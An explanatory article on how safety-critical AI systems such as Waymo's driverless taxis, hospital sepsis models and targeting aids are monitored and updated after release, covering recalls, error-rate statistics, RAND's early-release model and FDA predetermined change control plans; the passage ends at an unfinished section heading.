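# Learning and performance monitoring in safety-critical AI systems after release

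## What happens to an AI system after release

Learning and performance monitoring after release means changing an AI system once people depend on it and checking whether it still does its job. It covers how data from real use gets back to the developers, what they do with it, and how they or anyone else would find out that performance had fallen. It matters most for safety-critical systems. Knight's 2002 paper *Safety Critical Systems* applied that term to systems whose failure could kill people, destroy significant property or damage the environment, such as medical devices, aircraft flight control, weapons and nuclear systems. IEEE's reference entry *Safety Critical* adds serious injury to the list of harms and notes that such stakes place special demands on the evidence of reliability a developer must produce before deployment. That evidence is less useful for software that its maker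 keeps rewriting than for a machine that stays as designed.

Three examples will recur. The first is a driverless taxi like those that Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs in American cities. A spokesperson told the Miami Herald in May 2026 that the company provides over half a million trips a week. The second is a hospital model that estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a patient's vital signs and laboratory results, and alerts staff when the risk passes a threshold. The third is a military system that sifts imagery and other intelligence and proposes targets, which an officer accepts or rejects.

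The taxi acts on its own outputs, while the other two only advise. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes a similar distinction between autonomous and assistive AI in its glossary for medical products, and treats the two as ends of a spectrum. Advice can still be safety-critical, because a nurse who gets no alert may have no reason to check on the patient.

### Training, field data and error rates

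Each system is built around a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable values called parameters. During *training*, a computer adjusts these values until the model's outputs come close to the correct answers for a collection of past cases. The correct answer for a case is its *label*. For the sepsis model, the label is a later finding of whether the patient had sepsis. FDA's glossary describes the standard behind such labels as the best available method of establishing the truth. If doctors disagree about who had sepsis, their disagreement will affect the labels and, through them, the model.

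A *release* is a fixed version of the software that the maker puts into service. *Field data* is whatever the system records, or causes people to record, in use after release, such as a taxi's camera footage, patients' risk scores, or a nurse's note on why an alert was wrong. Most field data is unlabeled. For example, a log can show that a sepsis model scored a patient as low risk at noon, but someone still has to establish what was wrong with the patient then.

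Counting errors fairly also requires knowing the *exposure*, the amount of use over which they occurred, such as miles driven, patients scored or targets proposed. The *error rate* is the number of errors divided by the exposure. For example, six crashes in three million miles is the same error rate as two crashes in one million miles.

A single error rate is not enough to evaluate a system that raises alarms. Suppose a sepsis model scores 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis. It flags 40 of those 50, along with 95 of the 950 patients without sepsis. It has missed 20 percent of the true cases and raised a false alarm on 10 percent of the other patients, and 95 of its 135 alarms are false. Lowering the threshold would catch more cases but also raise more false alarms. A claim that the model makes fewer errors than doctors therefore has to specify whether it means missed cases, false alarms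 or both.

Every rate also holds only for the *operating domain*, the places and conditions the makers designed the system for. The car industry calls this the operational design domain. According to *Road Vehicles*, iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for the international standard, it includes both fixed and changing conditions, so a taxi's domain can depend on the weather as well as the location. A sepsis model's domain might be adult wards where certain blood tests are available, and a targeting system's might be particular sensors used over particular terrain.

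### Locked, updated and continuously learning systems

After release a system can stand in one of three relations to its own experience.

A *locked* system gives the same output for the same input until its maker replaces it. If a hospital runs a locked sepsis model for two years without a new version, the model will score the next patient exactly as it would have on the first day, even if it has scored a hundred thousand patients since. The hospital can still change which scores trigger an alarm by moving the alarm threshold. This does not change the model, and *Software as a Medical Device*, a textbook from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), allows for users choosing the operating point of a locked device.

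According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised about 1,450 such devices and evaluates each at one point in time, expecting it to remain largely unchanged in use. A maker that wants to change a device generally has to file again, unless the FDA has approved the specified changes in advance in a predetermined change control plan. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that only 43 of 794 devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had such a plan.

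Under *periodic updating*, the maker retrains or repairs the system outside live use and then issues a new release. Waymo, for example, identifies its taxis' driving software by release date and sends out new versions on a regular schedule. Such a system can be as fixed between releases as the hospital's sepsis model, so the public may see a series of locked versions as one improving product. Good results for one release are evidence about the next only to the extent that the two behave alike.

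*Continuous learning* means that a system changes its own parameters while in service, without a new release. One example is the iLet, an automated insulin system for people with type 1 diabetes that FDA cleared in May 2023. It starts with only the user's body weight. Every five minutes it takes a reading from a glucose sensor and computes a dose, and its three control algorithms (for background insulin, for doses beyond that background need and for meals) keep adapting to the user's needs. The manufacturer, Beta Bionics, called this "lifelong adaptive learning" in its summary for the regulator, which Innolitics reproduces. Each device adapts only to its own user, and a new user's device starts from body weight again, so other people's use does not in itself improve it.

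Regulators may have to approve an AI system that will later behave differently. FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, describes an adaptive algorithm as one that changes through a defined learning process. Reviewers can partly address the problem by inspecting that process, even though the parameters it will produce do not exist yet.

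Updating can also be both periodic and local. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the same textbook, describes a hypothetical hospital that begins recording two further blood measures, procalcitonin and IL-6, and retrains its copy of a sepsis model to use them, within limits the manufacturer has set. The chapter also distinguishes two jobs that are often lumped together as "human in the loop". One person may control what the model learns by deciding which new version goes into use, while another may control what the device does by overriding it at the bedside. Nobody controls what a continuously learning device learns, but someone can still override what it does.

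### What "learning from experience" can mean

In its 2019 paper, FDA called the ability to learn from real-world use one of the greatest benefits of AI software, but described the products it had authorised up to then as typically locked. The benefit was still largely a prospect. People use the phrase "the AI learns from experience" loosely. It may mean that the system changes itself, as the iLet does, or that the maker retrains the model on field data and ships the result. It may also mean that engineers hear of a fault and fix it by hand, in which case they do most of the learning themselves.

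The FDA divides adaptation into two stages, learning and updating. In the learning stage, the algorithm learns how to change, for example from new cases in its training database. The update happens when the new version goes into use. A company can therefore have a better model for months while its customers keep using the old one.

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, how a software update had caused a fault in its taxis. The software had for some time included features that keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, it sometimes classified a taxi waiting for a stopped school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the taxi drove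 on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. In October its engineers, investigating a rise in such events, traced the cause and developed a software change. On 30 October a safety committee decided to release the change as a hotfix, ahead of the usual schedule. The company installed it across the affected fleet, 3,067 vehicles according to the recall, between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

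Without field data, the engineers would have had nothing to investigate, but no car learned from having passed a bus. People noticed a pattern, found its cause and changed the software. Waymo did not say in the filing whether they retrained any component. The fault was also a *regression*, an error introduced by a new release. The older software had the same features for making way but, by Waymo's account, did not have this fault.

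Sometimes a company responds to experience by restricting where and when a system operates, without changing how it performs the task. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit, detected water that might be impassable, and went ahead at reduced speed. That same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather-related controls and map changes, while it developed a final fix (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Regulators can also impose such restrictions. California barred Waymo's cars from freeways days before the company issued two more recalls in November 2026, over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control (Sinkewicz, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, 2026).

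Restrictions like these can be sensible and quick to impose, but they complicate the statistics. If the taxis stop driving near floods, they will have fewer accidents in floods, and the overall error rate may fall even though the software handles water no better. A comparison of performance before and after the change has to use the same roads and weather.

### Three separate questions

Public debate about these systems tends to conflate three questions: whether the system is better than people, whether it is better than it used to be, and whether anyone would notice if it got worse.

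Whether a system performs better than people and whether it is improving are separate questions. Suppose human drivers have four crashes of some kind per million miles, one release of a driverless system has two, and the next release has three. The newer release is better than people but worse than its predecessor. If human drivers instead had one crash per million miles, and the releases had three and then two, the system would be improving but still worse than people. A locked sepsis model might outperform doctors on its first day and never improve, or it might lose its lead through drift, a change in the patients or their treatment that leaves the model out of date. Comparing a system with people requires a human benchmark, the error rate of people doing a comparable task in comparable conditions, while judging whether it has improved requires comparable records of the system at two different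 times.

In December 2025 The Washington Times reported that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 illegal passes of its buses by Waymo vehicles that school year. Five came after Waymo had told the district that an update had resolved the problem. Waymo's officials maintained that their vehicles were still much safer than human drivers. Both sides could be right, because the district was asking whether a particular fault had been fixed, and a low overall injury rate does not show that. Waymo's own safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses improperly and still decided on a recall.

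Regulators are still examining whether the repair worked. The district's letter was dated 20 November, three days after Waymo finished installing the hotfix, so some of the five later incidents may have involved cars still running the old release. That cannot explain further incidents in Austin in January 2026, which led to an inquiry by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of the remedy covering 2,895 vehicles. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents came after November 2025, when Waymo said that every affected car had the fix.

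That counts against the claim that the update cured the problem, but it is a weak measure of whether the cars got better or worse because it doesn't account for how much they drove in each period. The faulty release was in broad use for about two months, and the period since the fix is nearly six times as long. If the fleet had stayed the same size and the rate of illegal passes had dropped to a fifth, there would still have been slightly more of them after the fix than before. NHTSA also has to establish what caused the passes, since a taxi can pass a stopped bus for reasons other than the fault Waymo repaired.

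Conditions for noticing errors were about as favourable in this case as they get. Waymo owns every affected car and monitors the fleet, a school bus with its stop arm out is hard to mistake, and the police and the school district were watching too. Even so, the first known event produced no citation, and outsiders might never have counted it. Errors are harder to notice in a hospital. When a sepsis model gives no alert for a patient who then deteriorates, nobody can tell whether it made an error until someone reviews the records and checks whether there should have been an alert. Identifying a targeting system's error may require finding out who was in a building that a strike destroyed, and if nobody does, the error is not counted.

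## The claim that learning in the field will beat human error rates

A common argument for putting AI systems into use early is that they will learn from use, so their error rates will keep falling and eventually drop below those of the people who now do the job. Carmakers have made this argument most fully. The FDA has made part of it for medical software, and advocates of autonomous weapons have made a different part.

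### Who has made the claim

In October 2015 Tesla switched on Autopilot, which steers and changes lanes while a driver supervises. When a journalist asked how it differed from rival products, chief executive Elon Musk said, "When one car learns something, they all learn it" (Fehrenbacher, 2015, *How Tesla is ushering in the age of the learning car*). He added that each driver who used it became an "expert trainer". But the process Fehrenbacher described was periodic updating. Cars sent driving data to Tesla, which used it to train its algorithms, tested them and put them into later software.

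*Master Plan, Part Deux* (Musk, July 2016) set Tesla the goal of driving software "10X safer than manual via massive fleet learning". Musk expected regulators worldwide to want about 6 billion miles of driving before they approved it, and said the fleet was learning from just over 3 million miles a day. At that pace, reaching 6 billion miles would have taken about five and a half years. In January 2026, Musk said that safe unsupervised driving needs roughly 10 billion miles of training data (quoted in CleanTechnica, *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?*, 2026).

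Tesla's customers passed 10 billion miles driven with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the company's more advanced driver-assistance package, in spring 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026). Unsupervised driving in customers' cars did not follow, and Musk had by then postponed it to the last quarter of 2026 at the earliest. Total mileage shows how much opportunity a company had to learn, but it is a poor guide to how much the error rate fell.

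In *Two million miles closer to a fully autonomous future* (2016), Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, credited "accumulated experience" with turning a demonstration into a real product. At that stage, test drivers commented on the ride and engineers adjusted the software in response. Waymo (2023) later described its updates as working "as if a driving lesson for one teaches the whole fleet".

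The company has since automated much of the work. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a "data flywheel". A program called the Critic finds poor driving in the fleet's logs, and riders and residents report more of it. Other software labels the relevant data, and Waymo retrains its models on it. The new version goes through simulation and a safety review before release.

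Waymo also claims that its cars already have a lower crash rate than human drivers. On its safety page, it reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77, over 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Those figures pool several years and many releases, so they are little evidence that the system has improved over time.

The FDA made a narrower claim in its 2019 discussion paper. It wrote that adaptive software could keep improving after distribution, which the software could do without outperforming doctors. It proposed that manufacturers set their performance objectives and their method of making changes in advance, then monitor the results in real use. The FDA said the paper was for discussion and was not draft guidance.

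Advocates of autonomous weapons have mostly argued that the weapons should make fewer mistakes than people, which doesn't depend on the weapons learning in the field. Dastin and Dave (2021), in *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*, reported this view from Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense who in January 2021 was vice chairman of a government-appointed commission on AI. Work expected fewer casualties from misidentified targets and called it "a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis". The roboticist Ronald Arkin had made similar arguments for years.

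Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, comes closer to a claim about learning, though in his version the people held accountable for errors do the learning. In an interview that Gizmodo reported, he called it "a certainty" that military AI will kill people who should not have been killed, and said that holding people accountable will lead to better systems and fewer civilian deaths.

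### The six premises

The full argument needs all of the following to be true:

1. Using the system yields data about the errors that matter.
2. That data reaches the released system.
3. Updates remove more errors than drift and regressions add.
4. The error rate goes on falling until it is below the human rate.
5. Someone can show that it is below.
6. The harm done in the meantime is worth accepting.

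An independent search for errors could refute the assumption that more use brings errors to light. Reviewers could go through patients' charts, or match police reports to a fleet's logs, and find that many serious errors are missing from the developer's data. Supervised driving has a version of this problem. When a driver brakes just before a collision, the log records the braking, but the developer has to estimate what the car would have done. Waymo similarly says that driving without a human in the car exposes situations that human supervision might hide.

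Data can also accumulate without improving the systems in use. A hospital's locked sepsis model stays the same, however much data is collected, if its maker never retrains it. A carmaker may retrain its software, but some customers' cars may have hardware that cannot run the new release.

Testing whether updates do more good than harm would mean comparing the error rates of successive releases under comparable conditions. A flat or rising error rate would refute the premise that they do, for that system. A single regression would not, since the release that made Waymo's taxis drive past school buses may have removed other errors. A single repair is equally weak evidence that updates help overall. After heavy fog caused trouble for its cars in San Francisco in 2023, Waymo ran the same scenario on a newer release and found that it could handle the fog. The test showed that one fault had gone,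 but not what else had changed. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) refers to twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies before safety-relevant software updates and other major changes, so it does not take the net benefit of an update for granted.

A system's error rate can fall steadily and still never reach the human rate. Suppose a system makes 11 errors per million miles, 8 that retraining can fix and 3 that come from the limits of its sensors. If each year's updates halve the fixable errors, the total falls to 7, then 5, then 4, then 3.5. Every annual report will show progress, but the total will never fall below 3, so the system will never match human drivers if they make 2 errors per million miles. A long plateau above the human rate would therefore refute the fourth premise even where the first three hold.

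The fifth premise is about proof, since a system might have a lower error rate than people without anyone being able to demonstrate it. Tesla reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles under Full Self-Driving (Supervised), against one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver, according to Electrek. Tesla acknowledges that its comparison with government data requires unavoidable assumptions, such as those about unreported crashes, but calls the size of the safety gain "clear and undeniable". Even if the numbers are right, they measure a person and a program driving together, so they cannot be used to establish how often the program would crash alone.

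Tesla has also made stronger claims. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office in 2026, US senators wrote that the company's chief financial officer had reportedly called a car using the software "10x safer" than one with a human driver, and that the chair of its board had repeated the claim to shareholders.

Tesla reported 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles on its July earnings call, according to Compton (2026) in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. At the human rate that Waymo uses for its own cities, people would have had one or two injury crashes over that distance, so an average driver could easily have had none. Deaths are much rarer, and RAND researchers have calculated that a convincing comparison of death rates would take hundreds of millions of miles.

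The sixth premise is a moral judgment, so measurement cannot settle it, but evidence is still relevant. The premise would lose most of its support if developers could learn the same things at less risk to the public, or if the promised improvement never came.

### RAND's model of releasing cars early

In 2016, Musk defended the early release of Autopilot, writing that it would be "morally reprehensible to delay release" for fear of bad press or legal liability. His main reason was that the system, used correctly, was already significantly safer than a person driving alone. If that was true, the case for release did not depend on learning. The harder case is a system that is only slightly better than people, or still worse, and has to be in use to improve.

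In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the policy research organisation RAND estimated road deaths over the following decades under three policies for automated cars. The permissive policy let consumers buy the cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver. The two stricter policies made consumers wait until the cars were 75 or 90 percent safer.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) says that early introduction saved more lives over the long term in all 500 scenarios the two researchers ran. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* quotes the report's finding that early introduction also saved more lives over the short term in "nearly all conditions". The gain could be thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over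 30.

RAND illustrates the result with two scenarios. In the first, self-driving cars that are 10 percent safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020. They become about 90 percent safer by 2035, account for 80 percent of miles travelled 40 years after their introduction, and save an estimated 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators insist that the cars be nearly perfect, and sales start in 2040. Buyers trust these cars more, so the cars reach 80 percent of miles travelled in 30 years, but they save only an estimated 580,000 lives by 2070.

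Learning in the field explains only some of that difference. The cars sold early are nearly perfect in 2035, and the ones held back are nearly perfect by 2040, so real-world use speeds up development by about five years. Buyers in the first future also have a 20-year head start in replacing their old cars, and RAND names time as the most important factor.

The result still depends on the cars improving, as a rough calculation shows. The lives saved in a year are the deaths that human drivers would have caused, multiplied by the automated cars' share of travel and by their safety advantage. More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. If automated cars did 80 percent of the driving and stayed 10 percent safer than people, they would save about 3,000 lives a year (37,000 × 0.8 × 0.1). At 90 percent safer, they would save about 26,600. If the early cars never improved, the 90 percent safer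 cars would soon save more lives than were lost by waiting 20 years for them.

Kalra and Groves (2017) state in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the model does not predict how fast safety will improve or how quickly people will adopt the cars, so it cannot show which of these outcomes will happen. The user enters both, along with the growth of traffic, any change in the safety of ordinary cars, and how far owners can upgrade the automated cars they already have. The model then calculates how many deaths would follow if those entries were right. Citing *The Enemy of Good* as evidence that cars learn from use would therefore be circular. RAND expected them to learn because developers' small test fleets were accumulating miles slowly and wider use would accumulate them faster, but this is an assumption of the analysis. The analysis also assumes a starting point at which cars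 are 10 percent safer than people and have therefore already passed the human rate, although RAND conceded that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had done so.

RAND also disclosed that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles, and said this did not influence the work. The assumptions are public, so readers can check how much the conclusions depend on each one.

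Someone who was certain that automated cars would improve could use the same arithmetic to justify releasing them while they were still less safe than human drivers. When the cars do only 5 percent of the driving, a 10 percent safety advantage saves about 185 lives a year, and a 10 percent disadvantage leads to about 185 more deaths. Either number looks small next to the tens of thousands of lives a year that the cars could save later. RAND did not propose this, but anyone who argues that a system must be in use to become safe is relying on similar reasoning, which depends on the forecast of improvement being right.

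### Objections to learning on the public

Developers can learn a lot without exposing anyone to risk. Waymo (2020) reported more than 15 billion miles of simulated driving, compared with about 20 million on public roads. In Waymo's current simulator, other traffic reacts to the software, and the training process rewards good driving and penalises bad driving. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Showers Us With More Information On Driving Simulation* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its software masters complex scenarios "long before it encounters them on public roads".

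Yet Waymo also says, in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), that no amount of simulation, manual driving or work with test drivers can reproduce what the software meets when it is fully in charge. Both statements can be true. A simulator can produce a rare event thousands of times once someone has thought of it or a model has generated it, but unanticipated events also occur on the road. Waymo tests each release before deploying it, and its taxis still drove past stopped school buses. Self-interest may also play a part, since Waymo has many driverless miles and calls them irreplaceable, while Tesla has billions of supervised miles and has measured its progress in those.

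Waymo's history suggests that a company can make a system safe without first releasing a dangerous one. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* claimed early in 2023 that the cars were already effective in reducing injuries and deaths. A million miles is a small sample, but if the claim was right, the cars were safer than human drivers before they had much driverless experience to learn from. Most of the improvement must have come from simulation and from test driving with a person at the wheel. Waymo now reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, which is within the range that RAND treated as nearly perfect. The measures differ, since RAND counted deaths on all American roads and Waymo's figure leaves out freeways. Still, Waymo reached that level with a fleet it manages itself, over a tiny fraction of the roughly three trillion miles Americans drive each year. Driving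 at scale may be the best way to find rare faults in a system that is already good, but that is a much weaker reason for releasing one that is still worse than human drivers.

Another objection is that pedestrians have not consented to the risk from driverless taxis, whereas passengers accept some risk when they book one. Medical researchers ordinarily need a patient's consent before imposing a risk to learn something that will help others. On the road, regulators decide on everyone's behalf, and Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) pointed out that the traditional federal vehicle standards do not address automated driving systems. They thought public trust would require automated cars to match, if not exceed, the safety people expect of conventional ones.

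Defenders of early release can reply that pedestrians never consented to human drivers either, and that they have gained from the change. By Waymo's count, its cars have been in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected from the human benchmark. This reply works only if the system is already safer than human drivers, and even then some of the people it injures might have come to no harm with a human driver. If the system is still less safe, pedestrians are injured now while other people get the safety benefits later.

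Consent is an even greater problem in war. Civilians near a target cannot decline the risk or vote on the government that imposes it. Luckey's reply, that accountability will reduce later deaths, depends on someone finding out who died and why. If nobody investigates a strike that kills people by mistake, their deaths do not lead to the learning that was supposed to justify the risk.

Finally, a single notorious crash can end a programme that might have saved lives. Kalra raised this objection too, telling RAND that a backlash against even a relatively safe car "could grind the industry to a halt". Something similar happened to Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, which closed in the backlash after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, but the rest of the industry continued. SFCTA's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025), from the city's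 transportation authority, notes that one major operator has ceased operations there while another runs a full commercial service.

Good safety statistics offer limited protection against a backlash. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reported that a few incidents in which pets died had pushed Waymo to look for other ways to win trust. A developer can lower the risk by starting with a wider safety margin over human drivers and a smaller fleet, but it will then learn more slowly. Kalra thought the right threshold probably lies somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect. Users cannot find that threshold with RAND's model, because it can represent a backlash only as slower adoption, and they have to guess how much adoption would slow.

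## How field data reaches a deployed system

The argument's first two premises are that using a system yields data about the errors that matter, and that this data reaches the released system. Both premises hold fairly well for Waymo's taxis, but often neither holds for a hospital model.

### One event on the road

Suppose a Waymo taxi stops behind a double-parked delivery van, waits, pulls out to pass it and brakes sharply for a cyclist. Nobody is hurt, the passenger does not complain, and the taxi carries on working with its software unchanged.

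The Critic, the program that searches the fleet's logs for poor driving, may still find the event. Waymo has tuned it to detect rough turns and uncomfortable braking as well as unsafe or unlawful driving. Recordings can be labeled only if they are kept, but in its two descriptions of this process, the company does not specify which sensor recordings a car keeps or how much of them it uploads.

The event then needs two kinds of label, one for what was there and one for what the taxi should have done. For the first, labelling software has an advantage over the software in the taxi because it can use the later part of a recording, with the cyclist in plain view, to work out where the cyclist was a second earlier. No recording contains the second, because the taxi did something else. Waymo generates better alternative behaviour for such events and uses it as training data. This behaviour is an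 estimate of what the taxi should have done, probably a good one when it should simply have braked sooner and a less certain one when it was unclear who should go first.

Waymo trains large "teacher" models that are too big to run in a car, then trains smaller "student" models to imitate them. The taxis run the student models. The company once relied heavily on recordings of people driving, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage. A single encounter with a cyclist is one example in a very large collection, and adding it may or may not change how a student model passes a parked van.

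Waymo can recreate an event from the road in simulation to test what might have happened if its taxi had made a different decision. A simulated cyclist, for example, reacts to the taxi instead of repeating the recorded path. Waymo can also change the weather or the time of day by typing a description. The company uses simulation both to train new models and to validate new software (*Simulation City*, 2021). Because a model tends to do well on scenarios it has trained on, a fair test needs different ones.

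Waymo built the driving software, the simulator and the Critic on the same underlying model. It presents this as a strength, and improving the shared model should help all three. But Waymo also warns that without a discerning Critic the driving software risks "grading its own homework", and some of that risk remains when they share a model. If the model fails to recognise an unusual trailer, the taxi may misjudge it, the Critic may not flag the mistake and the simulator may never generate such a trailer. Complaints from riders, police officers and school districts are valuable partly because they don't depend on that model.

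A candidate release then goes through Waymo's readiness review. The twelve criteria cover the release's performance and known risks, and whether the company has the monitoring in place to catch new risks. An internal steering committee and an internal safety board take part in the decision. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company delays a change if the analysis reveals critical issues, and it keeps monitoring after approval. It later compares the review's predictions with field data.

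In the school-bus recall, this process took eight weeks, from the first event Waymo knew of to the last installation of the fix. The company corrected the new release instead of rolling back to the old one. A rollback is faster if the old version still works, but it brings back every fault the new version had removed.

Field data reaches Waymo's cars through periodic software updates, and people still decide whether to release each new version. Waymo is unusually well placed to use this data because it makes the software, operates the cars and can collect their logs.

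### Late and missing labels in hospitals

Hospitals hold their patients' records, so the maker of a hospital model may need an agreement and a good deal of technical work before it can see what happened to the patients its model scored. A maker that sells to fifty hospitals may get this information from only five.

Labels can also take months to arrive. Imvaria's Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 213 days between a patient's first assessment and final diagnosis. Because the software runs in the cloud, Imvaria may receive the scan immediately, but it has to wait for the final diagnosis and receives it only if the hospital passes it on.

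The study's labels were unusually good because surgical tissue was available for 94.7 percent of the patients. In ordinary use, Fibresolve is partly meant to spare patients a biopsy, but each biopsy it prevents would have provided the best evidence of whether the software was right.

*Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices* (Paulsen, 2024) describes the Sepsis ImmunoScore, a device that estimates the risk that a patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours. Because sepsis develops quickly, a reviewer could determine within days whether many of these patients had it. FDA requires makers of this type of device to have a plan for managing its performance after release, but someone still has to read the patients' charts, and the choice of charts can distort the result.

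The sepsis model from the first section caught 40 of 50 patients with sepsis. A hospital that reviews only the model's alarms will find none of the missed cases. If doctors recognise six of the ten missed patients by other means, the hospital's records will show that the model caught 40 of 46 cases, or 87 percent, when the true figure is 80 percent. If the maker retrains on those records, the four remaining patients will enter the training data as people without sepsis, and the new model will learn to give patients like them a low score.

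### Errors that leave no record

The number of errors in a developer's data is roughly the exposure, multiplied by the error rate, multiplied by the chance that someone or something notices each error. A rare error may not occur at all in a small fleet, so a developer could have perfect monitoring and still not know that the fault exists. If a fault occurs once in 10 million miles, a fleet that drives 3 million miles a week will produce about 16 cases a year. A fleet that drives 100,000 miles a week will produce about one every two years, and has a 59 percent chance of producing none in any given year.

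The third term is harder to handle because nobody knows its value. A collision, a hard stop or an angry passenger leaves a record, but if a taxi fails to detect a pedestrian who steps back onto the kerb, the log may show only smooth driving. Errors are most likely to go unrecorded when the system acts on a mistaken judgment without consequence. Collecting more miles of the same kind of data does not fix this, although an independent search for such errors might.

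Official databases have a similar gap. *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for governing adaptive medical AI, points out that FDA's adverse event database cannot capture a gradual decline in performance, because such a decline is not a reportable event. In its advice on updating AI devices, FDA does ask makers how they will track wrong diagnoses that do not meet the criteria for an adverse event.

Using a deployed system produces plenty of data about frequent and conspicuous errors, but much less about rare or silent ones, which may do the most harm in a safety-critical system.

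### Permission to change a medical device

Even a medical device maker with good labels may not be free to release software retrained on them. If a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, the maker ordinarily has to apply to FDA again, which is slow and expensive for software it might want to retrain every few months.

The predetermined change control plan, which FDA proposed in a 2019 discussion paper, was meant to let makers change an algorithm without applying again each time. A maker would describe the changes it intended to make and how it would make them safely. These changes would define a "region of potential changes" around the original device. The maker could make and document changes within that region, but might have to apply again for changes outside it. For example, a maker of software for managing the healing of scars could not use its plan to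 turn the product into software for diagnosing melanoma.

FDA warned that it might need new legal authority to do this in full, and Congress provided it in December 2022 (now § 360e–4 of the U.S. Code). The law covers all medical devices, not only those with AI. It requires a device to be safe and effective without the planned change, so a maker cannot win approval for a poor device by promising that it will learn. This requirement is nearly the opposite of the argument for releasing a system early so that it can become safe.

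In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025), FDA recommends that a plan have three parts. One of its hypothetical examples shows how they work. The device is intensive-care software that reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient starts to become unstable. Its maker wants to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms.

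The *description of modifications* gives the software's current sensitivity (the share of real episodes it catches) and the largest loss of sensitivity the maker will accept in exchange for fewer false alarms. It also covers whether people or software will apply the change, whether every hospital will get the same version, and how often updates will come.

The *modification protocol* describes how the maker will collect and label data, retrain the model, test it and issue the update. FDA wants the passing threshold fixed in advance. Suppose the original software catches 90 percent of episodes and the maker will accept a loss of up to 4 percentage points. On a test set of 400 episodes, the original catches 360 and the retrained version 356. The original catches ten episodes that the retrained version misses, and the retrained version catches six that the original misses. The estimated loss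 is 1 point, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 1. The whole interval is within the 4-point limit, so the retrained version passes on sensitivity. With only 100 episodes, the interval around the same 1-point loss might include losses of more than 5 points, and the retrained version would fail. The maker must also show that false alarms fell.

The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others. In this case, staff may respond better to an alarm that is usually right, but the software may miss more patients. FDA's example compares the retrained version with the original device. If the maker compared each version only with the previous one, ten updates could each lose a percentage point of sensitivity and still pass, leaving the software missing twice as many episodes as it did at first.

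If the retrained software passes, the maker updates the labelling, tells users and keeps a record, without applying to FDA. In a second version of the example, the maker discovers that the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. That could be a greater benefit than the planned one, but the plan did not mention it, so the maker has to apply again before marketing the software for that purpose.

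FDA also asks whether the maker has criteria for rolling back an update. However, these documents are recommendations and the plans are voluntary, as officials stressed in the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025).

### A real update under a plan

A deployed system can be updated without learning from its use in the field. Imvaria developed the second version of Fibresolve under a plan that FDA had authorised with the first. The new version considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity as well as the scan, but Imvaria trained its new component on the same group of patients it had used for version 1. The improvement therefore came from a new design and extra inputs, not from experience since release.

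Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, several of whom work for Imvaria, tested both versions on the same 300 patients, whose records dated from 2005 to 2018. Version 2 identified 37 of the 83 patients who had the disease, compared with 34 for version 1, and produced three fewer false positives. The researchers acknowledge that these differences were not statistically significant.

The plan required version 2 to meet the original accuracy targets and to show that it was no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1. It passed comfortably. This is a sensible way to stop a bad update, though 10 points is a wide margin for software that originally found only 41 percent of cases. Because an update does not have to improve on the previous version, a series of approved updates is not in itself evidence that the error rate is falling.

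### How many devices have plans

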